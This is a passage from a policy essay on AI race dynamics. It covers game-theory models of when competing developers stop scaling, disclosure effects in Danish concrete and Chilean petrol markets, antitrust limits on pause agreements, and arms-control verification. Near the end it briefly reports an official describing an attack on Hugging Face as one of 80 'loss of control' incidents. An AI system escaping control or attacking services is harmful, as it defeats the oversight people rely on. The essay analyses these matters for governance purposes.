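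These remarks are weak evidence of what the companies would do. A chief executive who meant to race regardless could safely say he favored a pause on a condition he did not expect anyone to meet. Hassabis was also answering a question about a full pause, while Amodei agreed only that a slower pace would be better.

Employees made a more formal request on 28 July, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people at the leading laboratories signed it, including senior executives. The blogger thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down now. It says that every company and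 country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. According to a count on the day it appeared, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter also says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. California's SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months by then, so the signers evidently did not think it had provided those tools.

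### When seeing a rival stop makes a difference

Transformer and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) both described the executives' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, so a company that saw proof that a rival had stopped would use the chance to pull ahead instead of stopping too.

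*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) argues that this changes once the technology becomes dangerous enough. A firm then prefers to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues, so the firms face a coordination problem. Information about what its rival is doing can therefore help a firm.

The next table adapts an example from the paper to show the difference. Scaling means developing more advanced technology. It raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 percent a year. Both firms discount future profit at 10 percent a year. The hazard is the yearly rate at which disasters occur while either firm is scaling, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. For simplicity, each firm either stops today or races forever, without seeing what the other chooses. The figures are the value of a firm's future profits, measured in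 years of its current profit.

| Hazard | Both stop | It races, rival stops | Both race | It stops, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (a 36% chance of disaster in a year) | 10 | 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 |
| 1 (a 63% chance in a year) | 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

At a hazard of 0.45, a firm does better by racing whether or not its rival races. Racing raises the firm's value from 10 to 20 if the rival has stopped, and from 1.25 to 3.3 if the rival races, so information about its rival doesn't change its decision.

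At a hazard of 1, racing against a rival that has stopped cuts the firm's value from 10 to 1.7, because the disaster will probably come before the firm can profit from its lead. But stopping alone is still a mistake, since the firm would face the danger from its rival's racing while its own share of the profits shrank. Two firms that would both gladly stop together could therefore race to disaster, because neither knows that the other would stop too.

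### How the model works

*Racing to Ruin* models two identical firms. Each advances at the same constant speed until it stops, after which it can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology (the frontier), and it stays the same or rises as the frontier advances. It comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both firms stop, and they can keep earning profits from what they have already built. Both firms know how large the hazard is at every level of technology.

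Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for a little longer. Continuing raises all its future profits by some proportion. It also risks losing all of them. The firm should therefore stop as soon as

proportional gain in profit per year ≤ hazard per year.

For example, if another year of scaling would permanently raise a firm's annual profit by 30 percent, continuing is worth it at a hazard of 0.2 but not at 0.4. The discount rate does not affect this choice, because it changes the value of the firm's potential gain and potential loss in the same proportion.

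### Why firms that see everything stop in time

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. They find that the frontier never passes a certain limit in any equilibrium. This limit is the point at which a firm tied with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too.

The proof works backward from the last firm still scaling:

1. If one firm has stopped by the time the other reaches the limit, the remaining firm would gain less from continuing than it would risk, so it stops.
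2. If both firms are still scaling at the limit, each knows that its rival would see it stop and, by the first step, would stop at once. Either firm can therefore bring the whole race to an end.
3. The most a firm could hope for by continuing is to pull ahead of a rival that stands still. At the limit even that is no longer worth the risk, so both stop.

Nobody has to sign an agreement or threaten anyone. The first step fails if the rival might not care about the danger, and the second fails if the rival might not notice the stop. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and face the same choice with one fewer competitor.

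There is also a lower limit on how early both firms can stop. In the model, a firm gains proportionally at least as much from advancing when its rival is more advanced. The last firm to stop usually has a rival that has made some progress, so it goes at least as far as it would if its rival had made none.

Within these limits, the race can end with the firms stopping either at different times, both before the upper limit, or together at the upper limit.

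### An example in which the firms share a market

A simple case, which is not from the paper, shows how far apart the limits can be. Let two firms share a market of fixed size in proportion to their technology, with both starting at level 1 and adding one level a year. A firm's profit is then

(1 + own progress) / (2 + own progress + rival's progress).

When the firms are level after t years, the proportional gain from pulling ahead is 1/(2(1 + t)) per year. With a constant hazard of 0.1, this gain exceeds the hazard until t = 4, which is therefore the upper limit. If the rival had never advanced, the gain would be 1/((1 + t)(2 + t)), which falls to 0.1 at t = 1.70. The table also shows the result for a hazard of 0.25.

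| Hazard per year | Lower limit | Upper limit | Chance of disaster by the lower limit | Chance of disaster by the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.70 years | 4 years | 16% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 years | 1 year | 13% | 22% |

In this example the race always goes to the upper limit, because neither firm ever gains by stopping first. If one firm stopped after two years at the lower hazard, its rival would continue until about 3.2 years and take a larger share of the market. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, so both continue for four years.

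Two firms that are level split the market equally whether they stop on the first day or after four years, so by continuing for four years they accept a 33 percent chance of disaster and gain nothing. During those years they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and perfect information does not get them out of it. Such information prevents only the additional danger beyond the fourth year.

The more hazardous technology also leads to a lower total risk of disaster, 22 percent compared with 33, because the firms give up sooner. This depends on the firms knowing the true hazard. If both believed it was 0.1 when it was 0.25, they would race for four years and run a 63 percent risk of disaster, even if each could see everything the other did.

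### Whether AI companies have reached that point

The model implies that a company interested only in its own profits would tolerate a high risk of disaster. Amodei said in Davos that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years. If profit grew at that rate, and all the growth came from developing better models, the company would stop only if the hazard exceeded 2.3 a year, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster within a year. The real threshold would be lower, since some of the growth comes from new customers for existing models.

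The hazard at which a company would stop would also be lower if its leaders cared about more than profit. If they considered a disaster ten times as bad as losing all the company's future profits, they would stop at a tenth of that hazard, or about a 21 percent chance of disaster in a year. AI company leaders' statements in 2026 suggest that some of them give weight to wider harm. Nobody has measured how much, so we don't know whether any AI company would now stop if it saw its rivals stop.

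Companies may also disagree about the danger. A developer that thinks disaster is likely could be ready to coordinate while another, with the same technology and profits, still wants to race. Publishing risk assessments might bring developers' estimates closer together, which would be a separate benefit of disclosure, but in the model, firms already agree about the danger.

### When firms learn of a stop late

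Next, Fudenberg and Koh let the news of a stop arrive after a random delay, the detection lag. The news is always true, but it does not show when the rival stopped. Until it arrives, the rival may still be racing or may have already stopped.

During the lag, a firm that stops first now loses profit to its rival while its own technology stands still, and the danger continues because the rival is still scaling. If the lag is long enough, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain eventually. Two firms that fully trust each other could still avoid this by stopping at the same moment, but neither would gain by stopping first.

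In the paper's example with steady growth and a constant hazard, the longest average lag at which stopping first still pays is

(hazard − own growth + loss to a scaling rival) / (discount rate × own growth).

With the numbers from the lower row of the earlier payoff table, this is (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5), or 15 years. Racing forever is worth 1.2 years of profit. Stopping first is worth 4.7 years of profit if the rival takes an average of one year to stop too, 7.7 if it takes an average of three months, and 9.1 if it takes an average of one month. If both stopped at the same time, it would be worth 10.

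The limit is 15 years, long enough to make coordination look very easy, because these imaginary firms have so much to lose. They expect an endless race to destroy them within about a year, and they value the distant future highly. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 50 percent, the same formula gives a limit of 1.4 years. The model therefore cannot establish whether AI companies need to learn of a stop within days or within years. It does show that firms can tolerate a long lag when the danger is severe, they are patient and the gains from scaling are modest.

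When the lag is short enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, though later than with perfect information. Each firm would like the other to stop first so it can gain a little ground before stopping too. But a firm can gain only a little during a short lag, while each day of joint racing harms both firms by a steady amount, so holding out for long is not worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot of the upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

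With the same numbers, their formula limits how far the frontier goes too far on average to about five months if the lag averages one week, and to 15 days if it averages one day. The true overshoot could be much smaller. This bound holds only if a rival's progress keeps hurting a firm by at least some fixed proportion, however advanced both become. The shared-market example does not meet this condition, because each further year of a rival's progress matters less than the last.

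### When a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but it could be a sensible company whose leaders do not believe in the risk, or a government determined to win. In their model, trust is a firm's belief that its rival is rational.

Firms can end the race in two ways. They can all stop on a date that everyone expects, or one can stop first and hope that its rivals follow. When firms can detect a rival's stop sooner, going first becomes more attractive, but so does cheating on a common date by racing on until the rivals' stop is confirmed. A firm that waits years for confirmation will probably cause the disaster, but waiting a few weeks adds little risk, so no firm keeps to the date when confirmation is that fast.

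This table compares the choices for a firm that thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. It uses the paper's formulas and the same numbers as before, with values in years of current profit.

| Average lag | Stop on the common date | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
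| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a four-year lag, keeping to the date is worth more than waiting for confirmation, so two rational firms can stop together, though they might also race forever because neither would stop first. With a one-year lag, waiting is worth more than keeping to the date, but stopping first is still worth less than racing, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a three-month lag, stopping first is worth more than racing, and coordination becomes possible again. Even then, the probability that two rational firms never stop can be as high as 56 percent.

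The bad range in this example runs from an average lag of about 2.3 years down to about seven months. A transparency law that shortened a very long lag to a moderately long one could therefore do harm, though shortening it further would help. The result depends on how much the firms trust each other. A firm that was nearly certain its rival would never stop would race at any lag, while firms that saw at least a 12 percent chance that their rival was rational could stop at every lag shown.

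An 8 percent chance is very little trust, and it matters only because the firms have so much to gain from a joint stop. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 50 percent, a firm would stop first only if it saw at least an 81 percent chance that its rival was rational for a detection lag of one year, or 46 percent for three months. In the original example, the figures are 11 and 6 percent. Faster detection lowers the trust a firm needs to stop first, but never to zero, because a rival that will never stop would keep racing however soon it learned that the firm had stopped.

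Amodei's explanation in Davos fits this part of the model. He was confident that he could reach an understanding with Hassabis, a competitor he has long known to share his concerns, but pessimistic about adversaries abroad. Better information about Google DeepMind would change little if Anthropic expects the rival it fears most to race regardless.

### If a company can start again

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were temporary, but a firm in the model stops for good. Fudenberg and Koh write that their upper limit no longer applies if a firm can resume, because the proof relies on stops being permanent. Firms could then race past the limit because each one's threats deter the other from stopping. They could also stop long before it, and stay stopped because each knows that if it resumed, the other would too. Fudenberg and Koh are still working on this case.

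Information could then help even firms in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the firms with a hazard of 0.45 in the earlier table have both stopped but can start again. A firm that secretly resumes gains ground until its rival notices and resumes as well, after which both race forever. A firm benefits from cheating only if its rival takes more than about ten years to notice. This calculation assumes that the rival always notices after a fixed delay and always retaliates. Less patient firms would need to be caught sooner to be deterred.

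Rivals also need to watch a paused company continuously, because it can resume training. If a company pauses for two weeks and its rivals learn of the pause a week after training has resumed, a rival that stops in response will be stopping alone.

The result would also change if the technology stayed dangerous after firms stopped developing it. A firm could not then make itself safe by stopping, so it would consider only how much further progress would add to the risk. In the shared-market example, the hazard is constant, so further progress would add no risk and the firms would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that making such a technology uniformly more dangerous prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to be ruined have less to protect. This case may better describe AI models whose weights anyone can download, since their developers cannot take them back.

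### What current laws let rivals see

To stop jointly, developers most need to know whether their rivals are still scaling. But none of the three American state laws requires a developer to tell the public when it starts, pauses or finishes a training run.

The reports that the state laws require provide the opposite of the evidence that would help firms slow down together. In the model, a firm eventually receives proof that its rival has stopped, and silence is ambiguous. Under the state laws, a transparency report proves that a developer was training until recently, but nothing proves that it has stopped. A laboratory that has released no new model for six months may have halted or be in the middle of its largest training run.

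It can also take a long time to discover that a rival has continued. Suppose two companies agree to stop on 1 March, but one secretly trains a new model for three months, uses it internally for six and releases it on 1 December. The other company would first see a transparency report on the model nine months after the agreement was broken, and would never see one if the model were not released. California's emergency office might learn of the internal model sooner, but only in confidence.

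Safety frameworks may be an exception, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the ones they publish. If a developer wrote a commitment to pause into its framework, its rivals would have a legal reason to believe it would pause. But the law does not require anyone to make such a commitment.

Rivals may learn of a stop sooner from a company's announcement, or from its employees and suppliers. But they can't be sure an announcement is true, and a company that wants others to stop could exaggerate its own restraint.

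Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", thinks AI companies in the United States should be more transparent about several things, including frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, according to a statement quoted by thezvi. The state laws mostly leave these private. Wolfe added that transparency alone would not solve an international race and that countries would also need a credible way to verify what others were doing.

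In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged the laboratories to work together to prevent a catastrophe caused by their rush to build highly capable systems. The laws do not require this cooperation.

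## What disclosure has done to restraint in markets and arms control

Companies in ordinary markets have sometimes competed less because they could watch one another, usually at their customers' expense. States have likewise limited some weapons when each side could count what the other was building. Unlike the formal models of the AI race, these are real outcomes, but they come from other fields, so applying them to AI developers requires inference.

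### Why sellers need to see a secret discount

Since at least George Stigler's 1964 article, economists have argued that a few large sellers can keep prices high only if each would soon notice another's secret discounts.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day while both keep their prices high, and $600 a day once they start a price war. A station that secretly undercuts the other earns $1,800 a day until the other notices. If that takes 30 days, the station gains $24,000 and then loses the same amount over the next 60 days of price war. Over 90 days, undercutting pays only if it stays hidden for more than 30 days. If the other station notices after 15 minutes, the gain is about $8 and the loss is about $36,000.

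### Danish concrete and Chilean petrol

In 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish what individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete. Sellers had stable list prices but gave many customers large confidential discounts. The authority hoped that builders who could see the discounts would shop around and push prices down.

*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) studied concrete prices in Denmark after the country's competition authority began publishing them. The authority collected invoice prices from 18 production sites in three regions and published figures for each site roughly every quarter, about three months late. Within a year, average prices for the two grades of concrete it tracked rose by 15 to 20 percent, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent.

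The change was sharpest in Aarhus, Denmark. The lowest prices stayed roughly constant until the first figures appeared in April 1994, then rose 20 to 25 percent by July. Sellers' prices had differed from the average by up to 30 percent, but this spread shrank to between 2 and 4 percent as sellers gave up their largest discounts.

A recovery in construction does not explain the jump well. Concrete production rose by almost 20 percent in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level, the industry had spare capacity, and cement became cheaper. However, Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions the authority left out, so they could not make the comparisons that would have settled the question. The authority stopped publishing the figures in December 1996.

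The published figures covered only the first month of each quarter, so a discount given in February would never have appeared. If publication did cause the increase, even slow and incomplete information was enough to cause it.

Chile provides stronger evidence, because its government introduced disclosure in stages. From March 2012, petrol stations in the Santiago region had to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The rest of the country joined by July. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used data from six cities to compare stations already on the website with stations not yet on it. Disclosure raised margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale price plus taxes, by about 9 percent on average.

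Drivers could use the website too, and the effect depended on whether they did. Margins rose by around 12 percent in the poorest areas and fell by 4 percent in the richest, where people searched for prices more often. Luco estimates that the average station earned an extra $27,000 in 2013.

Disclosure has had different results in other markets. Luco cites a study of Italian motorways in which signs showing nearby stations' prices cut margins by 20 percent, and one of Israeli supermarkets in which prices fell several months after online disclosure began. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations took twelve years to learn how to coordinate through a disclosure rule. Less information can also soften competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) found that petrol margins rose after a legal settlement cut off one company's access to detailed data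 on its rivals' prices. They argue that a company that cannot see its rivals' prices becomes more committed to its own.

### Why a loss to buyers corresponds to restraint in AI

Competition authorities regard higher margins as a harm, because drivers and builders pay for them. But the sellers are showing the kind of restraint that some people want from AI developers. A fuel station that keeps its price high gives up the chance to take its neighbor's customers, expecting the neighbor to do the same, much as a laboratory that spends two more months on safety testing gives up the chance to release its model first.

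Like restraint among sellers, restraint among AI developers would hurt buyers, who would have to wait longer for better models. But a race between AI developers might endanger bystanders, which a price war between petrol stations does not, so the delay could be worthwhile. The sellers in Denmark and Chile also profited directly from restraint, whereas a developer that slows down may lose revenue and gain only a lower risk of disaster.

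The next table lists the conditions that helped sellers coordinate and compares them to conditions in frontier AI. The last column is inferred from the disclosure laws and what developers already publish.

| Condition | Concrete and petrol | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few rivals | Usually fewer than five concrete sites could serve a customer | A few leaders, with others close enough to replace one that slows down |
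| Figures that cover nearly everyone | Almost complete in Aarhus; about half the sites in Copenhagen, where prices rose less | Much weaker for small and foreign developers |
| Comparable figures | The price of a standard product | Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds |
| Frequent figures | Quarterly in Denmark, within 15 minutes in Chile | Mostly at a model's release, which may come months after training |
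| Quick retaliation | A seller can cut its price the same day | A developer can resume training quickly but may need months to recover lost ground |

Frontier AI most resembles these cases in its number of rivals and least in how comparable the disclosed figures are. A concrete price is also the decision rivals care about, whereas AI developers publish documents that describe rules and finished models.

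Restraint depends as much on being able to retaliate as on seeing what rivals do. A Danish concrete maker that learned of a rival's discount three months late had lost some orders, but it could match the price and compete for the next one. An AI developer that learned after nine months that its rival had kept training might be a full model generation behind, so developers would need faster information than the concrete makers had.

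Chile's results also suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on who reads it. Business customers and investors compare AI models' capabilities closely, so published capability results may intensify competition, as the website did where drivers searched most. Fewer of them probably read about safety practices.

### Whether developers may agree to slow down

Competition law might stand in the way of an understanding like the one that Dario Amodei thought he could reach with Demis Hassabis.

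In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing and bare agreements among rivals to limit output as illegal, whatever their benefits. They judge more complex collaborations by their overall effect on competition, and would probably judge a shared method of testing for dangerous capabilities the same way. A pact among AI companies to stop training looks more like a limit on output, although the companies could argue that it restricts research rather than sales.

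A safety argument might not save such a pact. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court held that a defendant could not justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

The European Union's main competition rule specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development, though it allows some that benefit consumers enough. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case also shows how coordination can reduce caution. AI developers in close contact might likewise agree on weaker safeguards, which would save them all money.

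The law is more lenient toward companies that watch one another and decide separately. A developer may read a rival's safety framework and slow down on its own, just as the Danish concrete makers needed only the authority's newsletter to see one another's prices. Transparency mandates could therefore enable restraint that would be legally risky to negotiate. American competition law also generally protects developers that lobby together for a law that slows them all down.

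Public offers to slow down are harder to classify. In a 2026 essay quoted by the law and national security website Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. US regulators have sometimes treated an invitation to restrain competition as illegal even when nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled such a case with Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had explained on a call with investors how a price war might end. That case concerned prices, and no court appears to have considered an offer to pause dangerous research.

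Legal uncertainty itself discourages cooperation. Just Security, another legal website, reports that companies' lawyers won't let technical researchers contact their counterparts at other laboratories about security because the law is too unclear. The lawyers are likely to worry more about an agreement to delay products. Lawfare suggests that Congress could create safe harbors, which protect specified conduct from prosecution, modeled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks.

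US officials showed some flexibility in 2026. In April, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he was open to "creative solutions" but would still crack down on unlawful collaborations, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. The department and the Federal Trade Commission also asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations among competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics urged them to restore a general safe harbor for companies with a combined market share of up to 20 percent. That safe harbor would be of little use for a joint slowdown, which would work only if most of the leading developers took part.

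Leading laboratories cooperate when they share a commercial interest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information about attempts to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. That cooperation protects each company's lead, which some of them would have to give up in a slowdown.

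### The missile gap and satellite verification

Governments can make agreements that companies are not allowed to make, but they also need to know whether the other side is complying. The early Cold War shows what can happen when they don't know.

In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Because of Soviet secrecy, analysts could not count the missiles and had to estimate how many the factories could produce. American satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. In June 1961, US intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

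The photographs showing that the United States was ahead in missiles offer the best historical support for the view that credible information can slow a race. A laboratory that wrongly believes a rival has a far better internal model might cut its testing needlessly, and reliable disclosure could correct that belief. But the United States kept adding missiles after learning that it was ahead. The photographs removed one reason to hurry but left others, including the missile programs that had already begun.

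Satellites later helped the United States and the Soviet Union limit their arsenals. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare the failed 1964 negotiations over a freeze on strategic weapons with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced an agreement in 1972. They argue that better satellites made the difference, because each side could by then count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors.

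The 1972 agreement capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. Both countries then fitted many missiles with several warheads. An AI agreement that limited only what outsiders could see, such as the size of data centers, might likewise lead developers to compete harder on training efficiency.

Verification also doesn't explain why governments want limits. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Similarly, AI developers that could monitor each other perfectly would still need a reason to stop.

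### Why inspections can reveal too much

Arms control agreements are rare, even though stopping an arms race could save each side money and inspectors could check that both had stopped. Coe and Vaynman explain this with what they call the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side could use the information against it.

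In their model, one state can secretly arm and another can monitor it. Arming costs something in each round and has a limited chance of success. The monitoring state rewards the other for complying, and can withdraw the reward if it detects cheating or if the arming succeeds.

With made-up numbers, suppose arming costs a state 1 unit per round and has a 10 percent chance of giving it an advantage worth 50. The expected gain is 5 − 1, or 4. The agreement saves the two sides 10 units between them, so the state can lose a reward of at most 10. If monitoring detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability p, the expected loss from cheating is

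10 × (0.1 + 0.9p) = 1 + 9p.

Cheating doesn't pay when this is at least 4, so p must be at least one third. (The calculation ignores the small discount for waiting one round.)

If satellites and spies detect 40 percent of attempts to cheat, the two sides can make an agreement without inspections. If they detect only 20 percent, the state being monitored would have to admit inspectors. But suppose inspections that detect more than 30 percent would expose that state's defenses so badly that the other side would prefer to attack. Then no level of monitoring works, even though both sides would gain from the agreement.

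In the model, only the danger that inspections will reveal something of military value can make an agreement impossible. Without that danger, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several very different negotiations, including those over Iraq's weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that protected him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

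Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to military ones. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared that inspections would reveal how few military supplies it had.

A better-designed inspection can sometimes verify compliance without exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower ones. At a Soviet factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

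The historical evidence fits the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and other disputes also affected each negotiation. They calculate that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how often the trade-off was decisive.

Frontier AI seems more like aircraft than battleships. Outsiders can see a data center, but a laboratory can use the same chips to train a new model or answer customers' questions. To confirm that a laboratory had stopped training, inspectors might need to examine its computing records, which could reveal its methods. A company has more to fear from theft or imitation than from a military attack, but the trade-off is similar. The state laws require companies to disclose little about training, so they avoid most of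 this danger but can't be used to verify a pause.

An independent monitor could tell each side only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this would work only if both sides trusted the monitor to be impartial and to keep their secrets.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader might also persuade a rival to hold back by giving it something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states trying to develop transformative AI. Transformative AI here means a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

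One state begins with more knowledge than the other. In each period, each chooses whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Each discovery is immediately useful and has a small chance of being the breakthrough. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing.

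The bargain works only if both sides prefer it to a race. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will hold back, sometimes without receiving any help. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. When ordinary discoveries are worth more and winning is very important, the gap between the two sides may have to be neither too small nor too large for the bargain to work, which they call the Goldilocks effect.

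In their main numerical example, research produces a discovery 40 percent of the time, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The results depend on how many discoveries separate the two sides:

- With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking.
- With a gap of two, both sides accept the bargain.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader would rather keep its knowledge and risk a race that it will probably win.

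Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing to a quarter of its original value in this example, no gap allowed a bargain, because the leader no longer feared losing enough to share anything.

A leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race by sharing technology, even where offering money would fail. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out, the gap would keep growing until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader had no reason to pay. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. For some parameter values, the bargain can hold even when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries.

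This result qualifies Armstrong and colleagues' warning about publishing capabilities, because the states in this model can punish cheating they discover, unlike the teams in Armstrong's model. Stafford and Trager add that the older model assumes competitors know exactly how to win, which is not true of transformative AI.

The real-world parallel is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build them, but only nine have. Researchers dispute how much of this restraint the bargain explains. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, and the historian Dane Swango denies that the United States committed to such a trade.

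Even under a successful bargain, the leader keeps working toward the breakthrough while the laggard waits, so the frontier may advance almost as fast as before. The number of accidents falls because only one side is doing risky research. In the numerical example, the bargain halves each side's expected losses from accidents.

An AI company might also struggle to persuade a competitor to stay out of the race in exchange for technology, because the top two or three companies have been so close that a laggard could reasonably hope to overtake. This is uncertain, since the model measures gaps in discoveries and nobody knows how to convert them into months or benchmark points. Such a deal could also be challenged under competition law. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a drug company may break the law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper version of its drug. The bargain is therefore more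 realistic between governments.

A disclosure law could help both sides judge whether a deal was worthwhile by giving them better information about the gap between them. But a mandate that covered training methods would leave the leader with less to offer, because it could not trade knowledge it had already been forced to publish. The state laws on frontier models require so little disclosure about methods that a leader would still have almost everything to trade.

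## Who receives the information, how soon and in what detail

A leader that shows its knowledge to an inspector in confidence, instead of publishing it, can still trade that knowledge. The effects of a transparency mandate therefore depend on its design as well as on what information it covers. Legislators choose who receives the information (the public, rivals, a regulator or an auditor), how soon, in how much detail, and whether every serious competitor has to disclose.

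A description of a training method helps a follower only if it arrives before the follower would have found the method itself. If all developers take the same route, publication after three months wouldn't help a rival one month behind, but it could save up to six months for a developer nine months behind. To slow down together, rivals need to know quickly whether a company is still training, but they don't need to know its methods. A law could therefore require companies to report immediately when they start or stop a training run, while letting them keep their methods secret for years.

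Nobody has measured how these choices affect AI development. Recent agreements between companies and outside evaluators show what the companies are willing to reveal and to whom. Claims about the effects of more open regimes still rest on argument or theoretical models.

### Confidential reports to a regulator

Competitors can't read the risk summaries that officials in California and New York receive, or the documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, so these disclosures should have almost no direct effect on how hard competitors work or how fast they catch up.

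For the same reason, a confidential report can't by itself persuade a company that its rivals are holding back. Suppose company A would pause if it were at least 80 percent sure that company B had paused, but it thinks the chance is only 60 percent. A regulator then inspects B. The inspection would detect secret training 80 percent of the time and never produces a false accusation. If the regulator has to keep the result to itself, A continues. If the regulator may announce that it found no training, A's estimate rises to

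0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 88 percent

and A pauses. If the inspection could detect only 20 percent of secret training, the same announcement would raise A's estimate to just 65 percent. A needs a thorough inspection and a published verdict, but none of B's technical information. California's anonymized yearly report can't serve as this kind of verdict.

A regulator that could stop B would not have to publish anything, because A could rely on it to act. Earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder, Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service. He also wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. But unless the agency also had authority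 over training, B could keep developing a model it could not yet sell.

Confidential information may also become public later. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear whether officials learned of any of these incidents from the reports that SB 53 keeps confidential.

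### Evaluators inside the companies

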